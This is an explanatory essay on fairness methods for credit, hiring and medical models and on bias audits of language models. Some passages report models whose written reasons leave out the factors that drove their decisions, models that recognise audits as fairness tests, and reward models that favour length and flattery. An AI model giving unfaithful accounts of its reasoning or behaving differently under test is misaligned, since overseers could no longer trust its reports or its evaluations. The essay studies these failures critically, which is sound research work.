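The experts need to mark only some of the images. In a simpler test with artificial images, two rules gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Marking about 5 percent of the images was enough to make it learn the other. When every training step included marked images, 50 marked images, or 0.2 percent of the total, were enough.

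For the lender, marking zip code as irrelevant for every applicant would have much the same effect as deleting it. The method is more useful when relevance varies. A lender could mark zip code for car loans and leave it unmarked for mortgages, where the neighbourhood affects the value of the house. The method also needs no data on race. But it penalises only what the experts mark, so the model could rely on phone brand instead of zip code. Experts would also struggle to mark pixels in a chest X-ray when nobody knows which ones reveal race.

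### Fitting with the group, then averaging over it

Withholding the group makes zip code a substitute for it. We can avoid this by including the group while fitting the model, so that zip code gets credit only for what it adds, and then averaging over the groups:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_a P(a)\, f(x, a)$$

Here $f(x,a)$ is the fitted forecast for someone with features $x$ in group $a$, and $P(a)$ is the group's share of all applicants. The lender uses the model to make two forecasts for each applicant, one for each group, and uses their average regardless of the applicant's actual group.

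In the first lending example, the fitted model forecasts 10 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second, wherever they live. Averaging these forecasts over groups of equal size gives everyone 15 percent. In the second example, living in the South adds 4 points of risk, so the forecasts for the first and second groups are 14 and 24 percent in the South and 10 and 20 percent in the North.

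| | Group withheld: South | Group withheld: North | Averaged: South | Averaged: North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place has no effect | 18% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| South adds 4 points | 22% | 12% | 19% | 15% |

Averaging keeps only the 4 points that come from the place. Grabowicz and colleagues show more generally that averaging removes the protected attribute's influence from the model while preserving the combined influence of the other features. In the biased-reviewers example, it would give both degrees a score of 5 if men and women applied in equal numbers.

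The method makes forecasts less accurate. In the second example, 22 percent of Southerners default, so a forecast of 19 percent is 3 points too low, and the Northern forecast is 3 points too high. The method also can't separate the effects of place and group if everyone in the South belongs to the second group and everyone in the North to the first, because neither area would then contain both groups for the model to compare.

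Averaging also does not correct features that already reflect discrimination, such as the incomes of underpaid workers. For such cases, Grabowicz and colleagues propose working in stages. The lender would first model income and average out the group's influence on it, then use the corrected income to predict default. It would have to decide which features need correcting, much as it had to decide which causal routes to accept.

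*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) applies a similar average to existing models, weighting the two groups equally. The paper describes this as approximating counterfactual fairness, but it tests only whether the forecast changes when someone edits the group field, which is a much weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness. It also claims that averaging achieves perfect demographic parity under mild assumptions. Those assumptions can't hold in the second lending example, where the averaged forecasts are 15.8 percent for the first group and 18.2 percent for the second because more of the second group live in the South.

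### The right answers without the rule

A developer who has trained a model against a criterion still has to check that it learned what it was supposed to, because high accuracy doesn't show that it did. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) found this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, using artificial legal cases whose rules they knew exactly.

The cases, which they took from a 1993 study, concern an imaginary benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

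1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant isn't absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's savings are below £3,000.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying in the hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

Small neural networks trained on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, with 52 irrelevant features mixed in, were right about 99 percent of the time on new cases of the same kind. Their accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 percent on a test in which every applicant met all the conditions except possibly the one about age and sex. Rejecting everyone would have scored 57.5 percent. On a similar test of the distance condition, accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing.

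The networks could do so well on ordinary cases because the ineligible applicants failed about four of the six conditions on average. A network that had learned only four conditions could still identify nearly all of these applicants, so learning the other two would have improved its accuracy on the training data very little.

Steging and colleagues therefore changed the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives the results for the simplest network.

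| Training data | Ordinary test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases failing one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases failing one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much ordinary data helped less than a small set of better-chosen cases. With both changes, the networks came close to learning the two conditions.

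The researchers also used a real rule from Dutch law that determines when someone who causes damage must pay for it. The rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of those cases, scored 98 to 99 percent on ordinary tests. One condition for liability is that the act can be attributed to the person, for instance because they were at fault. When only this condition was missing, the most complex network still classified the person as liable 87.5 percent of the time. Its overall score on the test of this condition hid the problem, because most cases in that test met the condition.

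These tests work because the researchers wrote the rule themselves, or could take it from a statute. The lender has no agreed rule for who deserves a loan, but it can still test parts of one. For example, it could check whether forecasts change with phone brand among applicants with the same finances. If past applicants with expensive phones nearly always had high incomes, an ordinary test set would contain few cases that could show whether the model uses phone brand or income.

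### Same decision, different reasons

A model can also reach equal outcomes for two groups in different ways. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) studied whether credit models with similar outputs for two groups rely on the same features for both. They matched each applicant with someone from the other group who had similar finances and the same actual outcome. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score and compared the two patterns. The result is 0 if the features contributed in the same proportions and 1 if the patterns are exact opposites.

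Their training method adds two penalties to the prediction loss:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{odds}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reasons}}$$

The first penalises unequal error rates between groups, and the second penalises different patterns of reasons. The developer must provide group data and a list of financial features that are legitimate grounds for comparing applicants. Popoola and Sheppard leave zip code off the list because of its link to race.

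The protected attribute was sex in the test on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 people. An ordinary model gave 68 percent of people the same decision as their match but for different reasons. Three established fairness methods raised this share to about 90 percent, mostly by making decisions agree without changing the reasons. The new method lowered the share to 17 percent. The average difference in reasons fell from 0.56 to 0.21 on this data and from 0.48 to 0.08 on American census data. On mortgage applications from 2024, it fell from 0.36 to 0.16 according to the results table, although the text gives 0.26.

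Popoola and Sheppard go too far in describing different reasons for the same decision as disparate treatment under American credit law, because their measure also picks up innocent differences. Suppose a lender gives every applicant the same fixed weights for income and debt. Income will still contribute more to the score of someone with an unusual income, so two applicants with somewhat different finances will show different patterns under the same rule. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches can have this effect. The 90 percent figure therefore isn't a count of people whom a model judged by a different standard.

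When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model on German Credit with only the penalty on reasons, the gap in error rates vanished, but the model may simply have stopped telling applicants apart, which they say can happen when the penalty is too strong. They suggest instead that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of good risks that were approved, was 0.8235. A model that approves everyone would get the same score, because 700 of the 1,000 people in German Credit are good risks and $2 \times 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235$. It would also have no gap in error rates.

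The results still support the narrower claim that equalising outcomes doesn't equalise the reasons for them. Adding only the penalty on error rates left the share of people with matching decisions but different reasons almost unchanged, at about 71 percent.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can affect the groups very differently. In the version of the lending example where 1,000 applicants have savings, each of these savers has a 5 percent chance of default. The first group includes 750 of them and the second includes 250, and within each group savings are unrelated to zip code. If the lender has money for only 650 loans, any choice of 650 savers has the same expected number of defaults.

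| Who gets the 650 loans | First group | Second group | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers in the North | 600 | 50 | 32.5 |
| Savers chosen by lottery | 488 | 162 | 32.5 |
| All savers in the South, then a lottery among those in the North | 427 | 223 | 32.5 |

Training for accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these policies over another, so the choice could depend on an arbitrary detail of the software. That choice can matter under American law, because a plaintiff may win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

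A lender can search for such a practice by training many models with different features, random starting points and values of $\lambda$. It discards the models whose accuracy is too far below the best, then picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. Ross and colleagues offer a more systematic way to generate candidates. They train a model, mark the features it relied on most, and train the next model with a penalty for relying on those features, repeating this until accuracy drops or the models stop changing. In their test on artificial images, the first two models learned the two correct rules and the third learned nothing useful. They didn't study discrimination, but a lender could compare approval rates across the resulting models.

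Recent experiments suggest that the gains vary a good deal. In Popoola and Sheppard's census data, adversarial training reduced the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 18 to 12 points, while AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.895. In the 2024 mortgage data, it left the gap between white and other applicants at about 3 points. Arévalo and Oliva tested averaging on three datasets with three kinds of model, and it reduced the gap between groups by up to 38 percent while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. A court might not call a model that loses half a point "equally effective", since that loss could be expensive for a large lender.

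Searching through many models can also make the chosen model's gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender tests its models on 1,000 people from each group and approves about half of them. Chance alone then shifts the measured gap by about 2.2 points in either direction. If the lender tried 100 models with the same true gap and unrelated errors, the smallest measured gap would be 5 or 6 points below the true one. Models tested on the same people have similar errors, so the difference would usually be smaller, but the lender should still measure the chosen model's gap again on new applicants. This matters for a dataset as small as German Credit. Adversarial training appeared to reduce the approval gap there from 8.5 to 3.8 points, but both figures varied by 4 points or more between test sets.

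Failing to find a better model is weak evidence that none exists, partly because the search covers only the data the lender already has. The savings rule beat the zip-code rule because the lender asked applicants a new question.

Even a successful search can find the wrong kind of model. If the lender looks only at defaults and disparity, it will choose the policy that puts Southern savers first. That policy favours Southern addresses because people who live there are more likely to belong to the second group, just as the hiring model favoured long hair. A second-group saver in the North would have a 46 percent chance of a loan under this policy, compared with 65 percent under a simple lottery, even though the lender chose the policy to help her group.

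## What changes when the model reads free text?

The methods described so far start from a list of features. Suppose the lender asks each applicant for a letter explaining why she wants the loan, and has a language model read the whole file and recommend approval or refusal. The letter has no fields to delete, but it may mention a school, a church or a bus route, and its grammar may suggest where the applicant grew up.

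Removing one clue to a writer's group does little when many others remain. Suppose 60 percent of the second group and 40 percent of the first use each of ten expressions, and that within each group the use of one expression is independent of the use of the others. If the groups are the same size, the odds that a letter containing all ten came from the second group are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Deleting one expression lowers the odds to about 38 to 1. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research on nine language models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers had removed identifying details.

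A language model also learns its associations from different data. The lender's earlier model learned from the lender's own loans, so it gave weight to zip code only because zip code helped predict default. A general-purpose language model learns from a large body of text and then from people's ratings of its answers. If it marks an applicant down for her grammar, that may not be because people who write that way default more often.

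### Swapping the name

Researchers usually test language models by submitting the same file twice with different names and comparing the decisions. The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

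Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, from loans to organ transplants. They either stated the person's race and gender or implied them with a name. Claude favoured women and non-white people over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. Race had a much smaller effect when implied by a name than when stated, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant.

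Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. A pair contributes to the gap in callback rates only if the model calls back one candidate and not the other. GPT-3.5 called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so its gap is $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.1 percentage points.

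| Model | Released | Advantage for White names, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected at first when they tried to train prejudice out of the models. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about a whole generation of models.

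Swapping the name in a text changes the signal of an applicant's group but not the facts of her life. A model can therefore pass this test, like any test of perceived race, even if its forecasts reflect income she lost because of her group. Names also suggest class and education, so a model that gives different outputs for two names isn't always responding to race.

*PopResume* (2026) tries to capture some of what a swap misses. It generates résumés that match US population statistics, so qualifications differ between groups as they do in reality. It then separates the effect of a protected attribute through legitimate qualifications from its effect through features such as name and address. This applies path-specific fairness to documents, so somebody still has to decide which parts of a résumé count as legitimate.

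Audits also need to measure noise. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that harmless paraphrases of a medical case changed models' answers almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models in which rerunning an identical prompt changed the recommended action in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of pairs. The share of decisions that change is therefore a poor measure of bias unless the changes tend to go in one direction. In the hiring test of GPT-3.5, names changed 5.8 percent of decisions, but nearly a third of those changes favoured the Black candidate.

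### The same words in another dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English or Standard American English, without names. They tested twelve versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. Some of the tweets had the same meaning in both dialects. In one experiment, they told the models that the author was accused of a crime and offered the text as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. When told that the author had committed murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

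No court would decide a case this way, but the setup makes it easy to see what influenced the decision. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with Black people from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated the group, the average stayed near −1. In their view, developers knew to correct open racism, but the training data had no examples that taught the model to treat the two dialects alike.

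Newer models show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether people described in short texts were hireable. A Black name raised the share of "yes" answers by 3 percentage points on average, while writing the text in African American English instead of Standard American English lowered it by 30. On each test, all 19 models shifted in the same direction. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the direction of that effect is more certain than its size. An auditor who changed only the names would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants.

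It's less obvious what an employer should do about this. Someone hiring a copy editor can say that standard written English is part of the job. That defence is much weaker for a warehouse job, and there is no job to base it on when a model is asked only whether a person is "hireable".

Wording can also signal gender. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, so a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Five models, most of them several years old, estimated salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. On a subset of 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name and pronouns. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable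 effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study favoured women when deciding whom to call back. The two studies used different models and cues, so their results don't contradict each other. But an employer can't assume that a model that passes a callback test will also set fair salaries.

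### Loans and patients

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and emergency triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates who differed in name. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. For rankings, the hiring data ruled out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but the lending and triage data did not.

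Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the usual audit. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties might reflect identical qualifications. Either way, a tie shows little about how a model would treat applicants in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also placed the matched applications among candidates of varying quality, and only 2 percent of the models' answers then mentioned a fairness test.

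*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in mortgage decisions. The study used real applications that lenders had denied to create 8,373 pairs, each with one version showing the actual neighbourhood and another showing a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four models denied the version from the minority neighbourhood more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0 percent with the White one.

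The prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a number, which a lender could leave out. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when a lender gives a small model a suspect feature than about how leading models read a letter.

In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain cases that varied the patient's race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Ratings of pain hardly differed between groups, but the estimates for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible in one of the two experiments. The choice of model and settings affected the responses far more than the patient's race or sex did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending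 on the model and settings.

Other cues do affect medical advice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups with the same clinical details. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three models changed how urgently they would treat identical symptoms when told the patient's socioeconomic status. Only one, Gemini Flash, responded reliably to a zip code alone. The paper calls the change protective and attributes it to assumptions about patients' access to care. A doctor might deliberately make the same allowance, so a rule barring socioeconomic information could remove something useful.

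A model can also interpret some people's language less accurately than others'. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lost accuracy when patients gave their own accounts, even though the text stated neither race nor income.

### Telling the model not to, or editing it

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic information, and this removed most of the measured discrimination. The new decisions still correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the instructions hadn't simply made every answer the same.

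Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions are fragile. With short hiring prompts and an instruction against bias, the models they tested showed almost no racial gap in interview rates. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

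Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. An employer who tested one prompt would therefore learn little about how a model behaves with a different one.

Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal states at every layer, using a form of concept erasure for race and gender. Along the direction that separates two groups, the edit moves every state to the midpoint between the groups' averages instead of to zero. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, yet the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or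 Morehouse, or at Georgetown or Emory. This is an advantage over deleting names, which would leave that clue in place.

When Kim and colleagues erased race from chest X-ray models, the diagnoses barely changed. The hiring models' decisions did change, which is good evidence that those models were using the erased information. But the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open models, and an employer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

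### Reasons that leave out the reason

A language model's written reasoning can omit factors that affect its decision, so reading it is not enough to check whether the model meets a criterion. Karvonen and Marks found that, in one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never included either as a factor.

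In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for such omissions. One language model reads a sample of cases and suggests factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, a model writes two versions of every case, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. The researchers compare the tested model's decisions on the two versions, and another model checks whether the written reasons cite the factor. They report a factor if it shifts decisions significantly but the reasons cite it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

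The researchers applied this to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 points more often, and the researchers hadn't anticipated that tone would be a factor. They stress that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily improper.

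A model can mention a factor without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast often guessed an applicant's background from her name and then called it irrelevant to the loan. That statement doesn't show whether the background affected the decision. To find out, someone has to change the name to one that suggests a different background and run the model again.

A model can also give different reasons for the same decision. Agarwal and colleagues asked their models to choose from nine standard reasons for denying a mortgage. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. This was true even of Mistral-7B, whose denial rates barely differed. The reasons tell an applicant what to fix before reapplying, so the same borrower could face a longer list of problems because of where she wanted to live.

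Unreliable stated reasons are a particular problem for norms that restrict inferences instead of features, such as the American rule on character evidence. An audit that removes a defendant's past theft from the file can show that the theft affected the decision, but not which inference the model drew from it. That inference might appear in the model's written reasoning, but these experiments give little reason to trust what the model writes.

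### Graders that like long answers

Models also respond to irrelevant features unrelated to protected traits. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first moved candidates up by about a tenth of a place, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study.

The problem matters a great deal for reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the model it trains learns to write them. A confident tone could spread in the same way.

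*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this as a problem of counterfactual fairness, with length in place of race. Ideally, an answer's reward would stay the same if only its length changed. But it's hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. The method therefore trains the reward to be statistically independent of length. The paper's causal diagram implies that the ideal requires this independence, though the paper acknowledges that independence alone isn't enough.

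Independence can also be too strict a requirement. Suppose 80 percent of long answers and 60 percent of short ones are correct, and a grader awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so it fails the test even though it doesn't use length. This can't happen in the paper's diagram, because there the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is also unrelated to length. A developer has to check whether that is true of the answers being graded.

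*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests a related method that separates the causal and non-causal parts of a reward model's internal representation. On answers to mathematics problems, the average reward was almost the same at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of answers sorted by length. The rewards were also substantially less sensitive to length and flattery than those of competing reward models.

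*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. Some pairs of answers differ mainly in one relevant quality, and the grader learns to score the better answer higher. In other pairs, two answers to one question are placed under an unrelated question and labelled a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so training corrects the grader if it scores one higher for having bullet points. The developer has to specify what makes an answer good, but doesn't have to list every irrelevant feature in advance. This approach would also be attractive for the lender's letters if people could agree on what makes a good applicant.

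### Stating the norm in words

A developer could instead write the norm down and train the model to apply it. Anthropic describes an approach of this kind in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The constitution, which Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways rather than listing standalone principles, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

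Our lender might write: "Judge applicants by their own finances. Don't hold their neighbourhood or way of writing against them, but consider hardship that explains a gap in their record." This instruction covers expressions and schools that nobody thought to list. It also allows a fact to count for one purpose and not another, which a penalty on the whole feature can't do. The lender doesn't need a causal diagram or group data to write the instruction, and an applicant can read it and object.

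A model's written reasoning can also vary with the type of decision. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour for university admission, as a contribution to diversity, but dismissed it as irrelevant to a loan. Many people would draw a similar distinction, though others would object to counting background in admissions, and American law may forbid it.

The drawback is that the model has to make the difficult judgements. The phrase "their own finances" doesn't settle whether a brand of phone counts, and two versions of a model could answer differently under the same norm. A penalty at least gives the developer a measure of how far a model is from meeting the criterion.

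Experiments suggest that instructions may not stop a model from using inappropriate information. Agarwal and colleagues told their models that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision, but the gaps did not consistently shrink and sometimes grew. In the triage study, the effect of socioeconomic status also persisted despite an instruction to avoid bias. These experiments put the instructions in a prompt and mostly used small or older models, whereas a constitution shapes a model during training. Training could work much better, but the lender would have to test that.

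To run the test, the lender has to choose which cues to change, what to hold fixed and how large a gap to tolerate. These are most of the decisions that a formula would have required. The lender also has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, because Karvonen and Marks's models passed at first but failed once the prompt included a description of the company.
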